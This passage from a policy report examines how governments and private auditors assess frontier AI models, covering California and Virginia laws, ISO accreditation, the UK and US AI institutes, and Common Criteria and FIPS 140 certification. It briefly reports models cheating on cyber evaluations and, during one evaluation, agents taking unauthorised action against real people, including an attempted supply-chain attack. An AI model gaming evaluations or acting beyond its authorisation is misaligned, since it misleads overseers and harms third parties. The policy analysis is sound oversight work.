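Each IVO must report to the agency and the legislature every year, starting at least 12 months after its designation. If the agency takes all the time it is allowed, the first reports will arrive in 2029 at the earliest. Each report must summarise the IVO's standards and methods and describe any relevant changes in its governance, funding or application details. It does not have to list the IVO's audits, name the companies audited or disclose the findings.

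The office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, the bill's author, calls the scheme a voluntary framework in its press release, *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*. No developer has to hire an IVO or undergo an audit before releasing a model in California, and failing to meet a standard under the law does not by itself make anyone liable. The agency must state prominently on its website that publishing its criteria is not a state endorsement of any AI system or model.

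SB 813 gives audits a small role in court. If someone claims that an AI system caused harm, the fact that an auditor followed a standard identified under the law is relevant but not conclusive. For example, if a hospital sued a developer after criminals used the developer's model to shut down the hospital's computers, the developer could cite its audit as evidence that it took care. The hospital could answer that the auditor examined an older version of the model or only read policies.

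The final law provides little of the legal clarity that Fathom, the bill's sponsor, expects from verification. A developer might still want an IVO's assessment to show customers or insurers.

### How the two laws fit together

Both laws define a covered AI audit the same way and give the work to the same agency. From 2029, an IVO that conducts covered audits will also need to register to do so legally. Its designation will still be useful as evidence that officials have looked at its expertise, which a developer won't have from the state if it hires an auditor that is only registered.

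Neither law creates demand for audits. An earlier version of SB 53 would have required large developers to have an independent audit every year, and several bills on other uses of AI contained similar requirements, but none of these had become law by July 2026. According to the Assembly committee's analysis, California started with the auditors because the main obstacle was the absence of rules on who may conduct audits, what standards auditors must apply and who holds them to account, rather than a lack of interest.

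Bogen, of CDT, told CIO Dive that she saw the laws as a first step towards a system in which more audits are required or expected. California legislators could now write a short audit requirement that refers to a registered auditor or an IVO, without defining competence and independence again. But few organisations may bother to qualify while they have few clients. Illinois's audit duty, which begins in 2028, may unintentionally encourage more to do so, because an auditor could use a California designation to show competence.

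### What earlier versions of SB 813 would have done

The 2025 version was far more ambitious. The Attorney General would have designated private "multistakeholder regulatory organizations" for renewable three-year terms, according to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026). These organisations would have certified the safety of AI models and applications, and decertified any that no longer met their requirements.

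If a certified model had injured someone or damaged property, the court would have presumed that the developer had taken reasonable care. To win, the hospital in the example would have had to rebut this presumption by proving that the developer was careless despite the certificate. The final law does not include this presumption.

By June 2026 the bill had changed completely. It proposed a seven-member California Artificial Intelligence Standards and Safety Commission, which would have written two kinds of standard. A "minimum compliance standard" would have covered what state law already required, and an "advanced safety standard" would have been for systems that went substantially beyond that. IVOs would have specialised in applying the advanced standard.

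The California Chamber of Commerce objected that no seven people could know enough about healthcare, finance, transport and every other field that uses AI. It also asked whether the standards would be advisory or de facto regulation. TechNet, a trade association, warned that companies could face conflicting state standards, and pointed to similar proposals in Ohio and Connecticut. The Chamber's point about expertise was sound, though working groups of specialists could have supplied much of the missing knowledge.

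The legislature removed both the commission and the two kinds of standard. The advanced standard was the bigger loss because it would have covered whether a developer's safeguards were adequate and whether the remaining risk was appropriate, which the Illinois audit leaves out. The final law still requires working groups to help identify standards, and they must include engineers from competing AI companies as well as safety experts. But the agency's main task is to write criteria for choosing assessors, and each applicant proposes its own methods. Two IVOs could therefore apply different tests to the same model, reach opposite conclusions, and both keep their designation.

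### Virginia's HB 797

As introduced, a Virginia bill would have let IVOs apply for a licence from the Virginia Information Technologies Agency, according to VPAP's *HB797* (2026). The enacted version, in the Virginia General Assembly's *2026 Virginia Uncodified Acts* (2026), instead directs the legislature's Joint Commission on Technology and Science to evaluate whether a framework for IVOs is feasible.

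The commission had to consider how serious the risks from AI are, whether anyone can measure them, which standards and assessment methods already exist, what other states do and what a framework would cost. If it recommended a framework, it also had to evaluate a licensing scheme and decide whether a state agency could run one. Its report was due by 1 November 2026. The measurement question matters most, because an agency that doesn't know how to measure a risk will struggle to tell good assessors from bad ones.

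The Virginia General Assembly's *Evaluate Framework for Independent Verification Organizations* (2026), a budget amendment, set aside $25,000 for the study. That is less than a tenth of the lowest estimate for a single audit at AAL-1. It could pay for a survey of laws and standards, but would hardly cover testing assessment methods. The Transparency Coalition, which campaigns for AI legislation, thinks Virginia could consider a licensing bill in early 2027. In Congress, the proposed FRONTIER Act would create federal licences for IVOs.

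### Accreditation under international standards

Older industries usually rely on specialised accreditation bodies, rather than general-purpose state agencies, to judge technical skill. Most countries have such a body, such as the United Kingdom Accreditation Service, which assesses laboratories, inspectors and certifiers. ISO/IEC 17011, the standard for these bodies, requires them to be impartial and bars them from selling the same services as the organisations they accredit. Accreditation bodies also review one another under international agreements, which makes it easier for a buyer in one country to trust a test report from another.

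An applicant first states exactly which tasks it wants accreditation for. Accreditation for one task doesn't show competence at another, so a laboratory accredited to measure lead in water has not shown that it can measure radiation. Assessors read the applicant's procedures, visit its premises, interview staff and watch them work. People who took no part in the assessment then decide whether to grant accreditation. The accreditation body keeps checking the organisation afterwards and reassesses it at least every five years. It can suspend or withdraw the accreditation, or remove individual tasks from it.

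The applicant must meet the standard for its kind of work.

| Standard | Whose competence it covers | Nearest equivalent in frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 17025 | Testing and calibration laboratories | An evaluator that tests a model |
| ISO/IEC 17020 | Inspection bodies | A security team that examines a data centre |
| ISO/IEC 17029 | Bodies that verify or validate claims | An auditor that checks a developer's statements |
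| ISO/IEC 17065 | Bodies that certify products, processes and services | A body that certifies a particular model |
| ISO/IEC 17021-1 | Bodies that certify management systems | An auditor of a company's AI policies and procedures |
| ISO/IEC 17024 | Bodies that certify people | A professional body that examines individual auditors |

In principle, an evaluator such as METR could seek accreditation as a testing laboratory under ISO/IEC 17025. The standard allows a laboratory to use methods it has developed itself if it shows that they are fit for purpose. The laboratory must also evaluate the uncertainty of its measurements and, where it can, compare its results with those of other laboratories.

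The result of METR's test of GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on how METR scored the model's cheating, which suggests that this discipline could be useful but difficult to apply. An accreditor could require evaluators to choose their scoring rules in advance and explain the choice. Several evaluators could also test the same stored model, so that readers could see how far their results differed. But even if the evaluators agreed, they could all be wrong, because they have no reference model whose true ability to help a terrorist is known. A water laboratory, by comparison, can check its instrument against a sample with a known amount of lead.

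### What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers

An accreditation route already exists for one kind of AI assessment. ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, roles and procedures an organisation uses to control its AI work. The organisation must assess risks, consider how its systems affect people, keep records, audit itself and correct its mistakes. Independent certifiers check whether it meets these requirements.

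ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, adds to the rules in ISO/IEC 17021-1 for certifiers that audit AI management systems against ISO/IEC 42001. It covers, for example, how much the audit team must know about AI and how long it must spend on an audit. An accreditation body can check the certifier against both ISO/IEC 17021-1 and ISO/IEC 42006. Anthropic announced in January 2025 that it had obtained an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate from an accredited certifier.

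Such a certificate is reasonable evidence that a company manages AI in an orderly way, but little evidence of what a particular model can do. The standard does not set a maximum level of dangerous capability. The company chooses its own risk criteria, and the certifier checks that it has a proper process for applying them. The developer with the one-hour hacking test could document that test, review it every year, train its staff to run it and receive a certificate without the certifier running the model.

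Another problem is that a management-system certificate normally lasts three years, with a smaller check each year. At the pace Gomez and colleagues cite, a company would release about ten major models in that time. The certificate also has a defined scope, which may cover only some of the company's products and activities.

An accreditation body examines the certifier, and the certifier examines the company's procedures. A customer who sees both bodies and an international standard behind one certificate might wrongly assume that somebody had tested the model thoroughly. The certificate would be more informative alongside an evaluator's separate report on the model.

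### The UK's caution and a proposal for tiers

In September 2025 the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology published its *Trusted Third-Party AI Assurance Roadmap*, which covers AI assurance in general, not only for frontier models. The department considered certifying professionals, certifying assurance processes and accrediting assurance firms. It favoured starting with professionals, and planned to bring together experts to write a voluntary code of ethics and a framework of the skills assurance work requires.

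The department was cautious about accreditation mainly because the technical standards for AI assurance were still immature, and an accreditor needs settled standards to check firms against. Accrediting firms too early might reward them for carefully following a weak method, and a firm that later found a better one could have trouble getting it approved. The roadmap also listed assurance providers' lack of access to information as a barrier, which qualifications alone cannot remove.

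Certifying individual professionals first has a weakness for frontier AI, because testing a model for biological risk takes biologists, machine-learning engineers and security specialists, and few people could pass a demanding exam in all three subjects. A code of ethics would suit all of them, but to judge competence, assessors have to examine the whole team and its equipment. A certified auditor who leaves a firm also takes the certificate, but the firm's reputation may not change.

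Brundage and colleagues are keener on accreditation and propose a tiered programme. Tiers would suit the varied audits in their four AI Assurance Levels. A small team may be able to test a model for three weeks but lack the staff and security to monitor a developer for several years. With a single grade, an accreditor would have to either exclude that team or let it take on work beyond its ability.

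Tiers could also help new auditors enter the field. Accreditors normally want to watch an applicant at work, but an auditor may struggle to win work before it is accredited. An accreditor could watch a new team carry out a limited audit, then let it move up as its record grew. Tiers would also let governments start before they had standards for the most demanding audits, which partly answers the UK's concern. A law that relied on the programme would have to specify the tier it required, or a developer could comply by hiring an auditor from the lowest tier.

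## What national AI institutes do

A government that doubts private assessors, even well-qualified ones, can test frontier models itself. The UK set up an institute for this in 2023, and the US created its own under President Biden. These institutes can also develop methods for other assessors and advise the officials who make or enforce rules.

The UK AI Security Institute does all three jobs. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes the institute's mission as equipping governments with a scientific understanding of the risks from advanced AI. Its staff studied more than 30 frontier systems in about two years.

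The AI Security Institute's work on testing methods may matter more to other evaluators than any single test result. The institute gives away much of its software, including Inspect, a toolkit for running evaluations. Its index of publications, *Updates on AISI's work*, also lists findings about testing. In 2026 the institute's researchers found that evaluators can underestimate what an agent can do if they cap its computing power too tightly. They also found models cheating in every one of the institute's cyber capability evaluations. Private evaluators can use these findings to raise their limits and search their records for cheating before they publish a score.

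The institute's results can also lead to official advice within days. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) told British organisations to act after the institute published its December results (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*). An institute can't order a developer to do anything, unlike the European AI Office, which enforces the European Union's rules.

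### The UK institute and CAISI

CAISI, the American institute, is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which belongs to the Commerce Department. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), CAISI tests models for national security risks, mainly in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. Developers take part voluntarily. OpenAI and Anthropic signed early agreements, and AI Law Wiki (2026) reports that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI agreed in May 2026 to testing before release.

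The UK institute also works with AI companies by agreement. It describes its security work with Anthropic and OpenAI as voluntary, and it has research partnerships with Google DeepMind and Microsoft.

| | UK AI Security Institute | CAISI |
|---|---|---|
| Official status | Government organisation, established in 2023 | Centre within NIST |
| Access to unreleased models | Voluntary | Voluntary |
| Developers it works with | Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, OpenAI | Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI |
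| Main subjects | Cyber, biological and chemical risks, loss of control, safeguards, effects on society | Cyber, biological and chemical risks to national security |
| Publication | Frequent reports, software and accounts of its own mistakes | Some assessments; private terms in its early agreements |

The UK institute's technical team had more than 30 researchers by May 2024. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* calls the institute's testing team the largest of any government-backed AI body. The institute also funds outside research, and by February 2026 it and its partners had raised £27 million for work on AI alignment.

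In their published assessments, the two institutes measure what models can do but do not call any model safe. The UK government says its institute's trends report describes controlled tests and does not assess real-world risks.

### Executive Order 14409

In June 2026 the US government created a separate route for reviewing models before release. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), also known as Executive Order 14409, covers models with advanced cyber capabilities. The process has four steps:

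1. The National Security Agency (NSA) decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". Officials measure this with classified benchmarks.
2. A developer may ask the government whether a model it is building qualifies.
3. If it does, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners".
4. The developer and the government together choose the partners that will get early access, partly to help protect critical infrastructure.

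The 30 days come before the release to trusted partners, so officials may see a model well before the public does. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by a lobbying firm, reports that a May draft allowed up to 90 days, while some industry officials wanted 14 days. The order doesn't specify how the government should use its access. Just Security cites press coverage suggesting that officials would use the time to find and address vulnerabilities.

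The Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency lead the design of the process. They consult White House advisers and, through NIST, the Commerce Department. The order does not name CAISI, although Davis Wright Tremaine thought the new review might build on CAISI's evaluations. The proposed FRONTIER Act would create an Under Secretary for AI Security.

The order also states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits. A developer can therefore decline the review without breaking the order. But this provision does not limit the government's powers under other laws, and officials soon used some of those powers.

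**June and July.** The Brennan Center (2026) describes a "chaotic" federal ban on foreigners using Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, imposed within about ten days of the order. PYMNTS reports that the White House used export controls against Fable and a related model, Mythos 5. The White House then pressed OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to a small group of administration-approved partners. According to the blog post *GPT-6 Astra goes critical and OpenAI keeps the key* (2026), the restricted Anthropic model returned in July with the government involved.

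In August, the White House finished its voluntary AI framework on time but wouldn't disclose what it contained, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported some of the contents: the government would keep the models in high-security environments and log who used them, and officials from several agencies would share the review. The framework does not restrict open models after their release, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026).

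**September and October**

Six companies signed a separate White House commitment that includes independent audits. Duball describes the arrangement as self-regulation in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. The framework was still secret on 13 October, when Conner (2026) asked in *The Many Open Questions* which models it covered and who had seen it.

The order excludes compulsory licensing, so the framework is formally voluntary. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that it is voluntary in name only, and in practice this criticism has some merit. A developer considering whether to decline the review knows that officials have already restricted one rival's model and pressed another company to limit a release. Outsiders also can't check whether officials treat every developer alike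 while the framework stays secret.

### The UK tests of GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra

"Critical" is the highest grade for dangerous capabilities in OpenAI's safety framework. Before releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities. It later rated GPT-6.2 Astra Critical too. Outsiders had reason to want a second opinion, since a company might understate a danger to avoid restrictions or overstate one to advertise a powerful product.

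The UK institute published its own results on 1 December 2026. It had tested the models on a "cyber range", a simulated computer network that each model must break into and take over without human help. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) describes the range, called Zero Energy, as the network of an invented company that does sensitive commercial research. The institute spent five months building it with SpecterOps, a security firm, and the NCSC reviewed the design.

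The AI Security Institute's earlier ranges contained a weakness that staff had planted for models to find. Zero Energy had no planted weakness, so the models had to find their own way through, according to the institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026).

| Model | Result | Median time to solve | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Solved in 12 of 12 runs | 15.4 hours | $168 |
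| GPT-6 Astra | Solved in all 11 completed runs | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Failed every attempt | None | None |

Repeated successes give a lower bound on a model's success rate, by the same reasoning that repeated failures give an upper bound. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all twelve independent runs on this range, so its true success rate there is at least 78%, with 95% confidence. Both Astra models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built their own tools, which the institute had not seen in its ranges before.

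The institute attached several caveats:

- It switched off the safeguards that OpenAI uses in public versions of the models.
- The network had automated defences, but no security team was watching for intruders.
- It was smaller than most company networks and had no cloud systems or real users.
- A setup error gave the models more access at the start than the institute intended. They had no passwords, but they began roughly where an attacker with a foothold inside the network would.
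- The results are a minimum, because the models may be able to do more than this range required.

The institute concluded that its results support OpenAI's Critical rating. One of OpenAI's criteria for that rating is that a model can devise and carry out a new attack on a hardened target from start to finish, given only a general goal. The setup error weakens the evidence that the models meet this criterion. The tests show convincingly that the models can move through a well-defended network, but less about whether they can get in from outside. The institute plans to test the two starting points separately in the next version of the range.

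### Why this was not certification

The institute backed a claim that a model is dangerous, which is much easier to confirm than a claim that it is safe, because a few clear successes show that a model has an ability. The results don't cover OpenAI's safeguards, vetting of users or monitoring, all of which the institute would have had to test to confirm that the released product was safe.

According to Constantin, the institute tested GPT-6.2 Astra between 10 and 13 November, before the model's release. OpenAI published its safety documentation on 17 November, and the institute's report came out two weeks later. OpenAI did not need the report to release the model. The institute used a threshold that OpenAI had written, and its evidence concerned only part of that threshold. It did not review a private auditor's finding or issue a formal statement of conformity. A formal certification scheme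 would need a fixed criterion, a named version of the model and rules about the consequences of the result.

The report is still useful to a regulator. If OpenAI later argued that the model did not need strict controls, officials could cite the report as independent evidence of what the model can do without them.

### Which assessments should public bodies run?

Brundage and colleagues want private firms to carry out audits under public supervision. Stein, Gandhi and colleagues reach a more mixed conclusion in *Public vs Private Bodies* (2024), based on nine existing systems, eight American and one European. They divide an assessment into developing the method, collecting the evidence and judging it, and ask who does each part in each industry.

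Public bodies did more of the assessment work where the possible harm to outsiders was severe, the risks were uncertain, the claims were expensive to verify, and the assessor needed sensitive information. Stein and colleagues call this combination "criticality". Public bodies were also more involved where a few companies dominated the market, presumably because there were fewer assessments to do.

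In aviation, officials help write the tests, gather evidence and judge it. For radio devices, private assessors collect and judge the evidence, and the public body checks the assessors. There are too many devices for officials to examine each one, and a faulty one usually does little harm.

Stein and colleagues apply this to AI and propose that public bodies take a direct part in tests for severe risks when those tests need deep access to a model or sensitive information. One example is testing whether a model could help build a biological weapon. Private firms, supervised by a public body, could audit a developer's governance and most of its security, and run standard benchmarks. The Zero Energy tests fit this division, because publishing a detailed method for breaking into hardened networks could help criminals.

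Hands-on testing may also make officials better supervisors. In several industries, including aviation and medical devices, what public bodies learned from years of access to companies' information helped them write standard methods. Private assessors could then take over more of the work. A public body that only read private auditors' reports would find it harder to know when a method was ready to hand over.

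Stein and colleagues also estimate how many people public bodies would need. They take the number of staff doing this work in several American industries and scale it to an industry with $25 billion in revenue, their figure for US generative AI in 2024.

| Field | Public staff | Staff if scaled to AI | Share who are technical specialists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity of nuclear plants | 40 | 1,250 to 2,000 | 40–60% |
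| Aviation | 1,800 | 600 to 900 | 70–90% |
| Medical devices | 1,200 | 100 to 200 | 70–90% |
| Cybersecurity of power grids | Fewer than 30 | 250 to 400 | 70–90% |
| Financial securities | 30 | Fewer than 30 | 0–20% |
| Radio devices | Fewer than 30 | Fewer than 30 | 20–40% |
| Company accounts | Fewer than 30 | Fewer than 30 | 70–90% |

Researchers estimate that a large jurisdiction such as the US would need hundreds of staff if advanced AI is as critical as nuclear power or aviation. They call the figures rough. The nuclear estimate, for example, multiplies a team of 40 by more than 30. Revenue is a poor guide to workload, because six developers with one major model each need about the same amount of testing whether they earn $25 billion or $250 billion.

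Stein and colleagues assume that testing a model for a single threat could take up to a dozen people. If a public body tested one model from each of six developers for four threats, with a separate team of twelve for each test, it would need 288 testers. It could manage with fewer if the developers released their models at different times.

The larger uncertainty is whether AI belongs with the industries at the top of the table. Stein and colleagues rate each industry's conditions from 1 (low) to 3 (high) and average the results. Nuclear cybersecurity scores 2.66 and financial securities 1.5. They score advanced AI between 1.7 and 2.86, so it could resemble either. Their comparison reasonably supports public testing of the most dangerous capabilities. But it describes how governments divide the work without measuring which division works best, so it can't show that public testers would catch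 more problems than private ones.

### Objections to public testing

**Pay and recruitment.** The people best able to test frontier models can earn far more at the companies that build them. The UK institute has partly overcome this problem. It recruited leaders from DeepMind and Oxford in its first months and brought in expertise from SpecterOps to build its range. Governments could bring in more outside expertise through the standing pool of accredited experts that Stein and colleagues suggest. However, a government that can recruit 30 researchers may not be able to recruit 300.

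In the US, the problem may be that the experts work at the wrong agencies. Saif Khan, a former Biden administration adviser quoted by PYMNTS, complained that the government had not hired the specialists it needed to decide which models to approve. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine sees a good deal of expertise at CAISI and elsewhere in NIST, but the order gives the decision about covered models to the NSA.

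A public institute doesn't depend on repeat business, which can make a private auditor lenient, but it answers to politicians. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*, a commentary on the June restrictions, raises the suspicion that the administration was punishing Anthropic for insisting on limits to the military use of its models, though officials may have had genuine security concerns. The episode involved export controls, not a CAISI finding. Still, a government could use an institute's alarming test result to justify restrictions on a company it disliked, while ignoring a similar result for a company it favored.

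Publishing thresholds and results would make it harder to favor some companies over others, because outsiders could compare how officials treated each one. The UK institute publishes many of its results, but the American benchmarks for covered models are classified. Secrecy has a security purpose, since test details could help attackers, but the US government could still publish its thresholds in general terms and the reasons for each decision.

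Like METR, a public institute without legal powers needs developers to give it access voluntarily. A source told Axios that the American framework relies on companies wanting to be in the government's "good graces". This may work well for large companies that sell to the government, but a developer with a worrying model and little government business could refuse. The UK institute has so far published Zero Energy results only for OpenAI's models, so nobody can use them to compare OpenAI with its competitors.

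An institute can download open-weight models without permission. For closed models, Stein and colleagues recommend that regulators guarantee access. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* asks governments to strengthen public institutions so that they can test models before release.

Public testers can also cause harm. During a routine cyber evaluation in 2026, the UK institute found that AI agents had taken sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations. It published an incident report, investigated why one of the models, Mythos 5, had attempted a supply-chain attack, and changed its security. Any law that gives an institute access to more dangerous models should require someone independent to check how safely it tests them.

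### When one institute relies on another's results

If every country tested every model, developers would have to support dozens of similar assessments, and small countries would struggle to find the staff. Institutes could avoid this by relying on one another's results. They already cooperate closely. In April 2024, the UK and US institutes agreed to test models jointly, exchange staff, and share research and access to models. Later that year, the two institutes jointly tested OpenAI's o1 and an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The UK institute has also agreed to share research findings with Australia's institute, and the international network of institutes has run joint tests of AI agents.

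In a joint test, both institutes see the evidence and agree on the wording of the finding, whereas under mutual recognition, one institute would accept the other's finding as valid without repeating the work. A regulator might then use that finding as a basis for its own decision, if the law allowed it to use foreign evidence.

A joint test from July 2026 shows why the institutes would first need common methods. The UK institute and CAISI assessed Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, on a range called The Last Ones, which simulates an attack on a small, weakly defended network and includes a planted weakness. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 completed the range in one of ten attempts, each limited to 100 million tokens (the units of text a model processes).

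If Kimi K3's true success rate is 10%, a second institute running ten attempts would have a 35% chance of seeing no successes. In that case, the first institute would report that the model can complete the attack and the second that it failed every time, although neither had made a mistake. A lower token limit would make the disagreement more likely. Before relying on each other's findings, institutes would have to agree on the number of attempts, the limits and the version of the model, and publish uncertainty ranges with their results.

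National AI institutes would also need a way to check one another's work, as accreditation bodies do. An institute could occasionally repeat part of a partner's assessment and compare the scores, but only if it had access to the same model.

American secrecy could prevent this. Conner asks whether the White House framework stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments. Allies also cannot see a classified benchmark unless the US shows it to them. OpenAI gave the UK institute GPT-6.2 Astra before the model's release in November, three months after the White House finished the framework, so evidently the framework either allows some sharing or did not apply to that model.

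## How a public body certifies a private assessor's result

Like an institute that relies on a foreign partner's test, a government that relies on a private auditor has to decide how much of the work to check before endorsing the result. It might check only the auditor's credentials or spend months on new tests, and the certificate could look the same either way.

### Four degrees of public backing

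Suppose a private auditor reports that a developer's safeguards stop users from getting help with cyberattacks. A public body could back this finding in four ways.

| Degree of backing | What the public body does | Errors it can catch | Who is to blame if the finding is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising the assessor | Checks the auditor's staff, methods and conflicts of interest | An unfit auditor | The auditor, unless the public body should have turned it away |
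| Reviewing the report | Reads the report and perhaps the file behind it | Missing steps and conclusions that don't follow from the evidence | The auditor for its evidence; the public body for defects visible in the file |
| Repeating part of the work | Attacks some of the safeguards itself | Careless or invented results in the part it repeats | Both for the repeated part; the auditor for the rest |
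| Adopting the finding | Issues the finding in its own name | Only those it caught by the other means | The public body, although it may blame the auditor in turn |

Adopting an auditor's finding is a legal act that involves no checking in itself. A state can adopt a finding its officials have barely read, or repeat half the tests without adopting the auditor's conclusion. A law that states only that an agency "shall certify" an audit doesn't specify how much the agency must check.

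A public body may be immune from lawsuits over a faulty certification, even when it is at fault. In *United States v. Varig Airlines* (1984), an airline and the families of dead passengers sued the US government over a fire aboard a Boeing 707, arguing that aviation officials had certified the aircraft with a waste bin that could not contain a fire. The officials had left most of the checking to the manufacturer and spot-checked its work. The Supreme Court held that deciding how much to check was a policy choice, and that the government was immune from lawsuits over such choices.

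Four years later, in *Berkovitz v. United States*, the Court let a family sue over a polio vaccine. The family alleged that officials had licensed the vaccine without receiving the required test data, and officials had no discretion to skip that step. A statute that lists the exact checks an agency must make before certifying an AI audit could therefore expose the US government to more lawsuits than one that leaves the checks to the agency's judgement. It would also make the certificate's meaning clearer to the public.

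### Who tests, who signs and who can refuse

Governments already put their names to private assessors' work in several industries.

| Scheme | Who tests | Who signs | Who can refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common Criteria, for IT security | A laboratory that the vendor hires | A national certification body | The certification body; foreign governments, above an agreed level |
| FIPS 140, for encryption | A laboratory that the vendor chooses | A joint US and Canadian programme | The laboratory, by withholding its recommendation; the programme |
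| European vehicle type approval | A technical service, which may watch the manufacturer's own tests | A national approval authority | The approval authority |
| FDA third-party review, for medical devices | The manufacturer or its laboratory; a private reviewer reads the results | The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) | The FDA |

The last two schemes also control whether a product may go on sale, but the state could back an assessor's finding in the same ways without controlling sales.

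### Common Criteria

Common Criteria is an international standard for evaluating the security of products such as firewalls, routers and smartcards. *SoK* (Patel, 2026), a study by a former laboratory evaluator, describes how an evaluation works. The vendor writes a "security target", which lists the product's security claims and the parts the evaluation will cover. A laboratory sets up the product following the vendor's instructions, tests each claim and searches for known weaknesses. It sends a technical report to the national certification body, which reviews the work and issues a certificate. The public can read the security target and a certification report, but not the technical report.

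The process takes six months to a year on average, according to *How Do Organizations Seek Cyber Assurance?* (2022), and can cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. *sec-certs* (Janovsky, Jancar and colleagues, 2023) found 1,631 active and 3,725 archived certificates on the scheme's official website.

The laboratory can expose false claims by testing the product. It might find, for example, that the product offers only nine of the twelve encryption options listed in its security target. The national body is less able to check claims because it depends on what the laboratory recorded. If an evaluator enters a wrong password over an encrypted connection, the recording shows that the connection closed, but not why. To determine whether the product rejected the password for the right reason, a reviewer has to rely partly on the evaluator's notes.

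A certificate covers one version of a product in one configuration. It excludes anything the vendor placed outside the evaluation's boundary, which may include the features customers use most. Patel also finds that laboratories test some claims much less thoroughly than others because the product makes those claims hard to test, and the certificate doesn't show the difference. Patel worked at one laboratory under the US scheme and does not estimate how common these problems are.

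Some certified products have had serious flaws. Researchers defeated a certified card PIN-entry device by passing a paperclip through a hole they had made in the case and attaching it to the wiring inside. Another flaw, ROCA, let attackers recover secret keys from chips that had passed evaluation at high levels of assurance. Janovsky and colleagues built software that matches certified products to a US government database of known vulnerabilities, and nearly 90% of the matches they checked by hand were correct. Such matches can warn users of an affected product, but they do not provide an error rate for the scheme, because nobody has looked equally hard for flaws in every product and some flaws are in parts that the laboratory never agreed to examine.

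More than thirty countries belong to the arrangement for recognising certificates across borders. Members generally have to accept each other's certificates only up to the second of seven assurance levels, unless they have agreed on common requirements for that type of product. Governments have been more willing to share routine evaluations than demanding ones. They would probably also accept an ally's basic tests of a frontier model long before they accepted its finding that the model could not help build a weapon.

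### FIPS 140

FIPS 140 is the US standard for cryptographic modules, the hardware or software that encrypts data and protects the keys. US federal agencies generally have to use validated modules to encrypt sensitive information. NIST and the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security run the validation programme together.

NIST's *FIPS 140-3 CMVP Management Manual* lets the vendor of a cryptographic module choose any accredited laboratory that did not help design the module and has no financial interest in it. The laboratory tests the module, reviews its source code, tells the vendor about any problems and may help resolve them. Laboratories face penalties for submitting modules that don't meet the standard, so officials mostly see modules that a laboratory has already recommended.

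The laboratory sends officials its evidence with a signed letter recommending validation. Reviewers send back comments and can require more testing or documents, as NIST's *Modules In Process* explains. Once satisfied, they assign a certificate number and add the module to a public list.

On 24 November 2026, NIST's *Modules In Process List* contained 182 modules. Of the 174 it named, 65 were waiting for a laboratory to address officials' comments, which suggests that reviewers question much of what they receive. Another 12 were waiting for a review to begin, one of them since August 2025.

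These figures are an improvement. Lawlor (2025), in slides from the testing laboratory Lightship Security, counted 236 modules in September 2025 and estimated that the programme had about 15 staff. An Intel module that finished the process in May 2026 had been on the list for at least 341 days, according to sec-certs' *FIPS 140 MIP entry*. It spent 250 of those days waiting for its review to start.

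The backlog also changed how much the government checked. In February 2024 the programme announced it would provisionally validate modules that had been waiting since before 2024. Corsec's *Resolution on the CMVP's FIPS 140 Queue* reports that only 19 modules had completed validation under the new version of the standard since officials began accepting submissions in 2022.

According to NIST's *Caveats*, these "interim" validations mean that a laboratory has tested the module fully, but officials have reviewed the file only for completeness. The government therefore adopts the laboratory's finding after doing little more than recognising the laboratory. The module joins the same active list as the others, with a warning and an earlier expiry date. The warning is accurate, but a buyer who looks only for the word "validated" will miss it. The vendor can extend the certificate to the usual five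 years by submitting a follow-up report, which officials do review. Lawlor says interim validation did not significantly shorten the waits.

Officials now hope to automate part of the review. *Automation of the NIST Cryptographic Module Validation Program* (Celi, Calis and colleagues, 2026) describes a prototype that identifies which requirements apply to a module and notifies the laboratory of missing evidence. It can issue a certificate once the file is complete. This would save reviewers from having to request missing documents, but a complete file can still contain a wrong result.

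### European vehicle approval and the emissions scandal

A carmaker that wants to sell a new model in the European Union needs "type approval", which covers every car built to the same design. The carmaker can apply in any member state. A technical service, usually a private company that the national authority has designated, runs the tests or watches the manufacturer run them. The authority signs the approval, and the other member states must accept it.

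For years, the emissions test was a laboratory procedure with a fixed pattern of speeds that every carmaker knew. Volkswagen programmed diesel engines to recognise the test and cut their nitrogen oxide emissions during it. European law already banned such "defeat devices", but a technical service that followed the procedure correctly would have recorded a pass, as would a second service that repeated it.

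In 2014, researchers at West Virginia University found the evidence by using a different test. They drove three diesel cars on ordinary roads with portable instruments, in a study for the International Council on Clean Transportation, a nonprofit. The two Volkswagens among them emitted roughly 5 to 35 times the US limit. American regulators pursued the discrepancy, and in September 2015 Volkswagen admitted that about 11 million cars worldwide contained the software.

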